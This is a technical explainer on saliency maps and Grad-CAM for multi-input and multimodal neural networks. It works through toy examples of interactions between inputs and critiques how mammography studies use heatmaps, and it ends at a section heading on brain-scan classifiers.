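# Saliency explanations for multi-input and multimodal neural networks

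## How saliency maps work and where networks combine their inputs

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture that scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output of a neural network. A map laid over a chest X-ray might colour one patch of the left lung red and the rest blue, which a doctor would take to mean that the network's "pneumonia" output came mostly from that patch. The scores are called attributions because they assign shares of the output to parts of the input. Researchers developed the basic methods between about 2013 and 2017, mostly for networks that classify one photograph at a time.

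Many networks take more than one input. A mammogram classifier may receive two views (recordings of the same kind), such as X-rays of the same breast from different angles. A filter for social media posts may receive two modalities (different kinds of data), such as a picture and its caption. In *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023) say that an explanation of such a network should show which modality had the most impact on the prediction, which features mattered within each modality, and what the network learned about the relations between them. Saliency methods address the features within an input. How much they help with the rest depends on how the maps are calculated and where the network combines its inputs.

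### What a convolutional network computes

The standard image classifier of the 2010s was the convolutional network, and several of the best-known saliency methods were first developed for it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical example. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by learned weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero (called ReLU, for rectified linear unit) and keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 feature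 maps of 55 by 55 cells. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and each later layer does the same to the maps from the layer before it.

Deeper layers detect more meaningful patterns on coarser grids. When Zeiler and Fergus traced strong activations back to the pixels behind them, they found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. One map in the fifth layer responded strongly to image patches that seemed to have nothing in common, and the tracing showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. The fifth layer ends with 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells, or 9,216 numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every unit uses every number from the layer before, then turn these into one number per class.

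That number is the class score. The last step, the softmax, converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Saliency methods usually explain the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that maximise one class. The probability of "dog" can go up because the score for "cat" went down, so the "dog" score is the one to use for explaining "dog" alone.

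The gradient of the class score is a list of slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, computes all their slopes in one backward pass. Training adjusts the network's weights using slopes with respect to those weights, while a saliency method keeps the weights fixed and computes slopes with respect to the image.

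### Slopes, baselines and grey squares

Simonyan and colleagues built their saliency map from this list. They began with a linear model, where the score is $w^{\top} I + b$ for an image $I$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The size of each weight in this model shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. Their map shows the absolute value of the slope at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most.

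Sensitivity of that kind is different from contribution. In a linear model, practitioners measure a feature's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by its value, since a feature that equals zero adds nothing, however large its coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the same product, gradient times input, a reasonable starting point for deep networks, but give the counterexample $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, which only $x$ could have produced, but the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns $x$ a contribution of zero.

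Their remedy is the method of integrated gradients. It needs a baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of any evidence; for photographs this is usually a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

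In the example, with 0 as baseline, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ correctly receives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per map, where the plain gradient needs one. It is also easy to overlook that the attributions depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however much it affects the output. This is harmless in most holiday photographs but can be a problem in X-rays, where air is black.

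Occlusion doesn't use gradients. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the network's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. So a feature map can be strongly active even if the decision doesn't depend on it.

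Occlusion is a form of ablation, the removal of part of an input to see how the output changes. Like all ablation, it can produce inputs unlike any the network was trained on, such as photographs with grey squares. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop simply because the altered image is unusual, and such a drop looks the same as one caused by lost evidence.

### Grad-CAM

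In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) objected that pixel-level methods produce detailed maps that hardly change with the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the refined gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) instead works on the deep feature maps, where the patterns are closer to object parts.

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. The image goes through the network, and the program stores the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the score $y^c$ of the class $c$ to be explained, taken before the softmax. A backward pass then runs from $y^c$ down to those feature maps and no further. It yields one slope for every cell $(i, j)$ of every map $k$. Averaging the slopes over the $Z$ cells of a map gives a single weight for the whole map:

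$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} s^k_{ij}}{Z}, \qquad \text{where the slope } s^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of this map's pattern would, on average, raise the class score. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps up cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

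The result has the size of the feature maps, which is 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layers of VGG and AlexNet, two widely used image networks. The program enlarges it to fit over the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth transitions between neighbouring cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, and the soft outlines of the red areas typical of these maps come from the interpolation.

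Two of these steps discard information. The ReLU removes every region that counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only positive evidence, and without the ReLU their maps sometimes highlighted other objects and located the right one less well. The averaging discards where in a feature map the slopes were steep. The researchers describe the result as a partial linearisation of everything above the chosen layer, which in a network with several inputs can include the layers that combine them.

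The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because it offers the best compromise between meaning and position. Fully connected layers don't preserve where things are, and maps from shallower layers separate classes less well. Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), works only on networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages straight into the classifier. On these networks, the two methods use the same weights. Using CAM on any other network requires rebuilding and retraining the network, whereas Grad-CAM runs on any convolutional network without changes. The score can be any differentiable output, including an answer to a question about the image. This convenience probably explains much of Grad-CAM's popularity.

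Grad-CAM's measured advantage in its original paper was modest. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with boxes that people had drawn on ImageNet photographs. Counting only the network's first guess, the box or the class was wrong for 56.51% of images with Grad-CAM, 57.20% with CAM and 61.12% with the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. The network used for the Grad-CAM and gradient-map figures misclassified 30.38% of the images, whichever of the two maps was used. When five guesses counted, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

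Later variants of Grad-CAM mostly change how the feature maps are weighted. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, imagine an image in which three parts of an object activate three feature maps of 80 cells each, filling 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 in every active cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map, giving weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part barely shows in the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient, computed from higher derivatives of the score, so all three maps in the example get a weight of 1. This helps most when an image contains several objects of one class. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, survey other methods. XGrad-CAM weights each map by the product of its activations and their gradients. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each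 feature map, masks the image with it, and weights the map by the masked image's score. RISE works similarly but uses thousands of random masks. In their assessment, the gradient-based maps tend to be noisy and to cover only part of the object, while the masking methods cover more of it but blur the edges.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Comparing a saliency map with hand-drawn boxes measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person expects to see highlighted. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the network computed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that researchers had judged maps mainly by human opinion or localisation error, neither of which necessarily correlates with the reasons for the network's decision.

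The two can pull in opposite directions. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients highlight some pixels on the leaf as well. If the network does use the leaf, a faithful map should colour it, and the box test will mark that map down. A method that neatly outlined the most prominent object in every picture, with no regard to the network at all, would do very well on the same test. (Some researchers have checked for this by scrambling a network's weights and looking at whether its maps change.)

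Faithfulness is hard to test directly. One common test alters the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. A large fall suggests a good map, but the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between errors caused by altering the image, errors in the network and errors in the attribution method. They therefore relied on axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have, such as completeness. Axioms help to rule out methods, but they cannot verify a particular map of a particular scan, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

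### Where networks combine their inputs

A multi-input network can combine its inputs before the first layer, between inner layers, or at the final scores. A branch is the part of the network that processes one input before the network combines it with the others.

In input-level fusion, the designer stacks the inputs like the colour channels of a photograph and trains one network on the stack, without separate branches. *A review of deep learning-based information fusion techniques* (Li, El Habib Daho and colleagues, 2024) cites Lin and colleagues' classifier for Alzheimer's disease, which takes an MRI scan of the brain's anatomy as one channel and a PET scan of its metabolism as the other. The method is simple, but the scans must line up so that the same position in both channels is the same spot in the brain. It cannot combine a three-dimensional scan with a row of laboratory values.

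In feature-level fusion, each input passes through its own branch, and the network then combines the resulting features. Li and colleagues found this to be the most common arrangement in medical image classification. One of their examples is a model by Joo and colleagues that predicted whether a breast tumour would respond completely to treatment. Two separate convolutional networks processed two kinds of MRI scan, a small fully connected layer processed the clinical data, and a final layer took the three concatenated sets of features. The inputs don't have to line up or even be the same type of data. *Deep learning-based astronomical multimodal data fusion* (2026) illustrates this with the galaxy M51, whose image and light spectrum would be hard to place on the same grid.

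Decision-level fusion combines the separate predictions of each branch by voting, by averaging or with another small model. *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* (Krones, Marikkar and colleagues, 2025) mentions COVID predictors that combine CT scans, demographic data and clinical measurements in this way. One advantage is that the system can still work when a patient lacks one of the inputs.

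Fusion labels vary between papers, so it helps to check how each one defines them. Li and colleagues use the terms input, intermediate and output fusion, while others use early, intermediate and late. Krones and colleagues list "feature-level fusion" as another name for early fusion. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses "early fusion" to mean joining features that separate image and text encoders have already extracted, which would count as intermediate fusion in Li and colleagues' scheme.

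The fusion point limits which maps are possible. In an input-level network, the first filters add the channels together, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives a single map for the whole stack. That map can mark a region of the brain but cannot attribute the evidence there to the MRI or the PET scan. Pixel gradients keep the channels separate unless one takes the maximum over channels, as Simonyan and colleagues did for colour. In a feature-level network with convolutional branches, each branch has its own last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM can produce one map per image. The gradients behind each map pass through the fusion layers, so the map of one input can change when another input does. If a decision-level network only averages the branch scores, each branch has its own map, which the other inputs cannot affect.

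### Additive models and interactions

An additive model's score is a sum of terms that each depend on only one input, such as $y = g(x_1) + h(x_2)$. An interaction is any part of a score that depends on the inputs jointly and cannot be written as such a sum. The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* gives a clinical example in which a region of an image may be relevant or irrelevant depending on the patient's history. An additive model cannot express this dependence because it scores the image and the history separately.

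A very small model shows what saliency methods make of an interaction. Let the first branch of a network extract the number $p$ from the first input and the second branch the number $q$ from the second, and let the fused score be

$$y = p + q + pq$$

with $p = 1$, $q = 2$ and 0 as the baseline for both. With neither input present the score is 0. With the first alone it is 1, with the second alone 2, and with both 5. The inputs contribute 1 and 2 by themselves, which makes 3, and the remaining 2 appears only when they are together. Written as a recipe for any pair of inputs, the interaction is the score with both, minus the score with the first only, minus the score with the second only, plus the score with neither: 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2.

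The slope of $y$ is $1 + q = 3$ with respect to $p$ and $1 + p = 2$ with respect to $q$. The additive score $3p + 2q$ has slopes of 3 and 2 everywhere, so the two models have identical gradient maps at this point, although the first combines its inputs and the second only adds them. The maps match because a gradient map rests on a linear approximation, which at this point is $3p + 2q - 2$, and a linear function is always additive.

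The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cost sharing, handles the joint part more carefully. It is an input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could enter. If $p$ enters first, it adds 1. If it enters second, it raises the score from 2 to 5 and adds 3, so its Shapley value is 2. The contributions of $q$ are 2 and 4, which average 3. The values sum to the full score of 5, and each input gets half of the interaction. The exact calculation is infeasible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and hence 10,000! orders, and that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, many of them on odd, incomplete images.

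The table compares these results with those for two additive models. For Grad-CAM, $p$ and $q$ each count as a single-cell feature map.

| | $p + q + pq$ | $3p + 2q$ | $2p + 1.5q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither, first only, second only, both | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 0, 3, 4, 7 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Gradient | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
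| Occluding one input at a time | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Interaction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed second derivative | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input, Grad-CAM and occlusion assign 3 + 4 = 7 points for a score of 5, because each input gets credit for the whole interaction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values get the total right and distinguish the model from $3p + 2q$, but not from $2p + 1.5q$. For any method that returns one number per input, some additive model gets the same numbers, since one can always construct a sum with those numbers as its terms. Such numbers are first-order attributions. Exposing an interaction requires second-order attributions, which score pairs of parts.

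The natural measure of interaction is the mixed second derivative, which measures how much the slope for $p$ changes as $q$ changes. For a smooth function, it is zero everywhere if and only if the function is additive. It equals 1 for $p + q + pq$ and 0 for both sums. But many real networks consist largely of ReLUs and linear steps, and such a network is made of linear pieces on which second derivatives are zero, even when the inputs interact. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues use $\min(p, q)$ at $p = 1$ and $q = 3$ to show that integrated gradients (1 and 0) and Shapley values (½ and ½) can disagree. The mixed derivative at that point is 0, yet the scores with neither input, the first only, the second only and both are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the entire output is interaction. Comparing the four scores detects this interaction, but the result depends on the baseline. If the neutral value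 of $q$ in the running example were 1 instead of 0, the interaction would be 1 instead of 2.

The measured interaction also depends on which output is used. If two branches contribute scores of 1 and 2 and the network adds them, the total is 0 with neither branch, 1 or 2 with one branch, and 3 with both, so there is no interaction. The logistic function converts these four scores to probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, which give an interaction of about −0.16 only because probabilities level off near 1.

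Under these definitions, fusion type is only a loose guide to whether a network can model interactions between modalities. Krones and colleagues write that late fusion cannot model them, which is true of systems like the one in *HADES* (2026), where the output is a weighted average of the branch scores and is therefore additive. It is not necessarily true when another classifier receives the branch outputs, as in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, because that classifier may respond to combinations of them. The breast tumour model of Joo and colleagues counts as feature-level fusion, but as Li and colleagues describe it, only a single fully connected layer follows the join. That layer computes a weighted sum, so the model is also additive before the final conversion to a probability. A network with several layers after the join can learn interactions, but measurement is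 needed to determine whether it has.

The computation needed to measure every pair of parts, one from each input, grows quickly. Two images with 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grids have 392 cells in total, which fit on two heatmaps, but there are 38,416 pairs with one cell from each image.

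## Two mammogram views and an ultrasound image: one heatmap per input

The simplest way to explain a network with several image inputs is to make one Grad-CAM map for each image, without considering pairs of images. The breast cancer classifier MDL-IIA is a useful example because it takes three images and combines their features at two depths. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) built it to predict the molecular subtype of a tumour that doctors have already found (*Predicting breast cancer types on and beyond molecular level*).

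The subtype guides treatment. Luminal A and luminal B tumours carry hormone receptors, so doctors can treat them with hormone therapy. HER2-enriched tumours carry a different receptor, for which targeted drugs exist. Triple-negative tumours have none of these receptors, which leaves chemotherapy as the main option. Pathologists normally determine the subtype by staining a biopsy sample, but the sample is only a small piece of the tumour, and other parts may differ. Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict the subtype from images that almost every patient already has at diagnosis: two mammogram views, one from above (craniocaudal, or CC) and one at an angle from the side (mediolateral oblique, or MLO), and an ultrasound image.

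The dataset has 3,360 cases from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 2,688 for training and 672 for testing. Radiologists marked each tumour, and the network receives patches cropped around the marks, with some normal tissue at the edges, rather than whole images. The patches are resized to 256 by 256 pixels.

### Three branches with attention between them

Each image has its own branch, based on ResNet50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. After the first stage of feature extraction, the network joins the feature maps of the two mammogram views and passes them through an attention module, while the ultrasound maps go through a separate module. After more convolutional layers, the network joins the maps of all three images and passes them through another attention module. It then averages each feature map over its cells, which leaves 2,048 numbers per image, or 6,144 in total. A fully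 connected layer turns these into four class scores.

Self-attention computes each cell's new content from all cells, not just neighbouring ones as a convolutional filter does. For every cell, the module computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one cell's query with another cell's key measures how well they match. A softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1, and the cell's new content is the weighted sum of all the values. Because the module works on joined maps, its output at a position in one image can depend on the content of the others. The last module also multiplies whole feature maps, and then single positions, by factors between 0 and 1 that it computes from the joined maps. If such a factor depends on the ultrasound image and multiplies a mammogram feature, the result is a product of two inputs, like the $pq$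 in the running example.

A network with only the ultrasound image classified 81.1% of the test-set tumours correctly, and one with only the two mammogram views classified 82.0% correctly. Using all three images gave 84.4% without attention and 88.5% with the full MDL-IIA. The version without attention seems to have just one fully connected layer after the join, so it can only add up the branches' contributions. The additional 4.1 points may not come only from interactions between the images, because attention can also improve the features within each image, and it adds parameters. Squeeze-and-excitation, an off-the-shelf attention module that reweights feature maps, already raised the accuracy to 86.0%.

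Zhang and colleagues also gave 168 of the test cases to six radiologists, who were right 56.5% to 68.0% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.6% of the time, and the network was right 84.4% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the network, since radiologists don't train for this task and leave it to pathologists. All the images came from one mammography system and one ultrasound system at a single hospital.

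### The ordinary formula, three times

Zhang and colleagues explain a prediction by applying the ordinary Grad-CAM formula to each branch separately, so the MLO view, the CC view and the ultrasound image each get their own weights and heatmap. A single backward pass from the class score provides the gradients for all three heatmaps.

They show one case of each subtype. On the mammograms, they report that the network focuses on spiculation (fine lines radiating from the tumour) for luminal A, an irregular shape and poorly defined margin for luminal B, calcifications for HER2-enriched, and a regular shape for triple-negative tumours. They take the maps as confirmation that the network integrates features from both modalities and focuses on the most predictive ones.

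I̶t̶ is hard to get that much out of these maps.

A standard ResNet50 reduces a 256-pixel image to 8 by 8 cells, so each cell in a heatmap from its last layer is 32 pixels wide. Such a map can mark the edge of a tumour, but the shape, the margin and perhaps some calcifications all lie within the same red area, and the viewer picks one of them as the reason for the prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the maps can reveal predictions based on misleading signals outside the tumour. That would be valuable, but cropping has already removed most of the image outside the tumour, and when a tumour fills most of the cropped image, a red area will usually fall on it.

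After the last attention module, a cell in the ultrasound branch may carry information from the mammograms, so a red spot on the ultrasound image need not mean that the evidence came from there. How much this matters depends on which layer was used for the maps, and the main text doesn't name it. More basically, three maps with red areas on the tumour don't establish the claim about integration, because a network that merely added up three separate scores would also produce them.

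### A two-branch example in numbers

Suppose a network takes a mammogram and an ultrasound image, and each branch ends in a single 2 by 2 feature map. One mammogram cell is 4, one ultrasound cell is 8, and all other cells are 0. The network averages each feature map, which gives $p = 1$ for the mammogram and $q = 2$ for the ultrasound image, and computes the score from the running example, $y = p + q + pq = 5$.

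If one mammogram cell rises slightly, $p$ rises by a quarter as much, and $y$ rises $1 + q = 3$ times as fast as $p$. The slope for every mammogram cell is therefore 3/4, which is also the Grad-CAM weight, and the active cell's heatmap value is 3/4 × 4 = 3. For the ultrasound cells, the slope is $(1 + p)/4 = 1/2$, and the active cell's value is 1/2 × 8 = 4. The two maps again add up to 7, although the score is 5, because each includes the whole interaction.

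If we replace the ultrasound image with a blank one and its features all become 0, the weight of the mammogram's feature map drops from 3/4 to 1/4. The heatmap then peaks at 1 instead of 3, even though the mammogram and its features haven't changed.

| | Both images | Ultrasound blank | Mammogram blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Peak of the mammogram map | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Peak of the ultrasound map | 4 | 0 | 2 |
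| Mammogram peak after separate rescaling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ultrasound peak after separate rescaling | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show the effect of colouring the maps. Common Grad-CAM software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before assigning colours. The peaks of 3 and 4 therefore turn the same red, as does the peak of 1 that remains when the ultrasound image is blank. A reader who sees only the coloured mammogram cannot tell whether the ultrasound image contributed anything.

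Rescaling can also make a negligible input look important. If the score were $y = p + 0.01q$, the ultrasound map would peak at 0.02 and the mammogram map at 1, but after rescaling both would have an equally red spot. A doctor who saw them would reasonably conclude that the network had relied on both images. The ReLU can cause the opposite error. With $y = p - q$, the ultrasound image lowers the score, but the ReLU removes the map's negative values and leaves it empty, as if the image had no effect.

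In real networks, changing one input can alter the pattern of another input's heatmap as well as its overall magnitude. A branch has hundreds of feature maps, and a different ultrasound image may raise the weights of some mammogram features and lower those of others, which moves the red area. Unless the network is additive, the mammogram's heatmap therefore depends on the ultrasound image paired with it.

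### Common scales and missing views

An easy improvement is to divide both maps by the highest value in either, which puts them on a common scale. The peaks in the example become 0.75 and 1, and readers can again see the difference between an important input and a negligible one. If the scale also stays fixed when one input changes, they can see the drop from 3 to 1 as well.

Colour shows peaks, but evidence can be spread out. If the ultrasound feature map had the value 2 in all four cells, $q$ would still be 2 and the score would still be 5. The heatmap would be 1 in every cell, much paler than the mammogram's peak of 3, although its total would still be 4. Printing each map's total next to it would therefore help. In an additive network that averages its feature maps and applies one linear layer, the total before the ReLU is exactly what the branch contributes to the score. This doesn't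 hold when the inputs interact, as they do here, where the totals sum to 7 but the score is 5. The additive score $3p + 2q$ would give the same peaks and totals on any scale.

Removing whole views distinguishes these two networks. The four scores, with neither image, each image alone and both images, give an interaction of 2 for $p + q + pq$ and 0 for $3p + 2q$. This takes only three extra runs of the network per patient.

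Repeating Grad-CAM with one view blank can locate part of the interaction. In the example, the active mammogram cell drops from 3 to 1. The difference of 2 is the interaction, and it appears at the mammogram cell involved. With $3p + 2q$, which has no interaction, the cell would stay at 3. In a network with many active cells, the difference would not show which part of the ultrasound image each mammogram cell interacts with. That requires second-order attribution, which researchers have applied to the image-text model CLIP.

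The weakness, as with all ablation, is that a blank view may be unlike anything in the training data. This problem is smaller if the training data include cases with missing views, as in one of the recent mammography studies. The example also assumes, for simplicity, that all of a blank view's features become 0.

### Two-view mammography in 2026

Early networks processed the CC and MLO views in separate branches until the features were pooled or concatenated. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (2026) notes that this may discard cross-view relations that radiologists use. Newer networks are designed to capture these relations, so it matters more that the usual heatmaps cannot display them.

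The study with missing views is *Calibrated Transformer Fusion for Dual-View Low-Energy CESM Classification* (Alkurdi and Sallow, 2026). Its network distinguishes normal breasts from those with a benign or malignant finding, with 96.88% accuracy. Two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, each process both views, and a small transformer combines the four resulting lists of features. Of the 566 breasts in the data, 131 have only one view, and the missing view is replaced with zeros. The four-score comparison would suit this network well because it was trained with blank views, but the paper instead compares separately trained networks. One with only the CC view reached 89.10%, and a simple two-view network reached 95.95%. Some of that gap may come from the 66 breasts without a CC view, for which the one-view network apparently received a blank image. This comparison measures how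 much the second view helps in training a classifier, not how much a trained two-view network used that view for a given patient.

For individual patients, Alkurdi and Sallow show a Grad-CAM map for each view next to a 5 by 5 table of attention weights. The table covers five tokens, which are the four lists of features and one that collects the result, and each weight is the share that one token draws from another. Pairing the maps with the table is a sensible attempt to show the fusion as well as the locations. But attention weights only describe how the transformer mixes its tokens, and a token with a large weight may still have little effect on the score. The heatmaps also cover only the ResNet, so they omit whatever the DenseNet contributes.

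Surulimani Ramaraj, Rajaguru and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning based adaptive fusion of CC and MLO views*, multiply the features of each view by a learned gate before adding the two views together. Each gate depends only on its own view, so this step is additive. Any interaction between the views must come from the later layers, which are two attention modules and a small classifier with a ReLU. Their network classified 92.1% of cases correctly on VinDr-Mammo, a public Vietnamese dataset. They present Grad-CAM maps for selected samples, including a failure in which the red area is diffuse and lies partly next to the annotated lesion. They call the localisation coarse and give no numerical measure of it. Including a failure is helpful, but one success and one failure are too few to show how common either is.

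The plainest warning comes from Makram, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Breast cancer detection and classification via a robust deep learning approach*. They write that Grad-CAM maps are qualitative evidence and no direct proof of diagnostic reliability or clinical significance, and that radiologists would have to assess them before anyone drew stronger conclusions. Their own maps illustrate the need for caution. The network computes a gate $A$ between 0 and 1 for every position and feature, and fuses the views as

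$$F_{\text{fused}} = A \odot F_{CC} + (1 - A) \odot F_{MLO}$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. Makram and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to $F_{\text{fused}}$ but show results for both views. The fused features have only one grid, and its top left cell combines the top left of the CC view with the top left of the MLO view, which generally show different tissue. Grad-CAM on this grid has the same defect as on stacked inputs, since it cannot assign the evidence to one view. Running the backward pass one step further, to $F_{CC}$ and $F_{MLO}$, would give each view its own map. Makram and colleagues observe that the fused network's maps are more concentrated around the lesion than those of a single-view network. As with MDL-IIA, though, they had used lesion masks to crop the images around the lesion, and the fusion module improved accuracy by only 0.39 percentage points, to 97.12%.

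Only one of these four studies had doctors rate the maps. In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, Triqui and Kaid-Slimane (2026) trained a network to distinguish two neighbouring categories of breast density on which radiologists often disagree. Two radiologists, one of them a co-author, judged whether the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM in 100 randomly chosen test cases matched relevant glandular tissue. By consensus, 54 maps matched fully, 31 partly and 15 not at all. Rating a random sample is a better test than showing a few chosen examples, but it measures plausibility (whether the maps make sense to radiologists), not faithfulness (whether they reflect what the network used). Any of the 15 mismatched maps may accurately show that the network used the wrong tissue.

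Triqui and Kaid-Slimane's accuracy figures suggest that combining the views added little for this task. Networks given only the CC or only the MLO view reached 85.6% and 85.5%, averaging two single-view predictions gave 86.8%, and the full network reached 87.0%. They describe the classifier after concatenation as dropout (the random omission of features during training) and one linear layer. If that is all, the class score is a sum of separate contributions from each view, and neither view's heatmap can depend on the other view, although they write that concatenating the features lets the network learn correlations between the views.

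### How researchers test explanations in mammography

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 14 journal articles published between January 2015 and mid-January 2026 that met its criteria. Five relied mainly on saliency or attribution maps added after training, six on networks designed to be interpretable, and three on scores for individual features. The reviewers graded each study by the strongest test it applied to its explanations. Five studies offered only a visual impression, seven made measurements on their own data, and two checked the explanations on data from another source. None tested whether the explanations helped radiologists read mammograms or changed how they worked.

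Fourteen studies are a small sample, and the criteria excluded conference papers, preprints and studies of mixed modalities that didn't report mammography results separately. The 14 also don't include the two-view papers from 2026, but those papers fit the pattern: three rely on visual impressions and one has ratings by radiologists.

The most direct test of Grad-CAM in the review is a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues. It uses the Pointing Game, which measures how often the highest point of a map falls inside a box that a radiologist drew around the lesion. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, Grad-CAM++ 0.30 and Eigen-CAM, a variant that ignores the class, 0.35. The scores were nearly the same on cancers that the network had correctly detected (0.41, 0.31 and 0.36), so even in those cases the peak of the Grad-CAM map was outside the box more than half the time. Either the maps were unfaithful or the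 network used tissue elsewhere in the breast, and the Pointing Game scores can't show which.

Mellado, Mayeta-Revilla and colleagues (2025) report higher Pointing Game scores in *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning*. They moved a small window across each high-resolution mammogram and classified every section separately. The map assembled from these local predictions scored 0.64, and a second map, based on how the network's features changed when they hid parts of the window, scored 0.56. These scores are only loosely comparable with Grad-CAM's 0.41 because the data and networks differ, and Mellado and colleagues had trained their network on crops of annotated lesions. They also treat each view independently, and they note that most attribution methods cannot show interactions between different regions of an image, let alone between images.

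A heatmap that highlights tissue outside any lesion may be correct when the network predicts cancer years ahead, so a box around the lesion isn't always the right standard. Pesapane and colleagues describe work by Klanecek and colleagues on networks that predict future cancer. For cancers less than about a year away, the attributions resembled those of a lesion detector, but for cancers more than three years away they reflected general properties of the breast, such as its density.

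The reviewers also object that many studies present their explanations only as overlays on single images, which under-represent how a network combines evidence across views and breasts. One of the reviewed networks, AsymMirai, avoids this by predicting cancer risk from local differences between the left and right breast, an intermediate result that a radiologist can inspect. Its explanation therefore compares two images, but is limited to the left-right comparison that its designers built in.

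## Brain scans with clinical or genetic data: explaining unlike inputs

The same method can explain two mammogram views. But when one input is a brain scan and the other a row of test results, researchers usually explain the scan with a heatmap and the test results with a bar chart from a different method. Readers can't use the heatmap and bar chart to work out which input mattered more, though they often want to know.

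### An Alzheimer's classifier with two kinds of explanation

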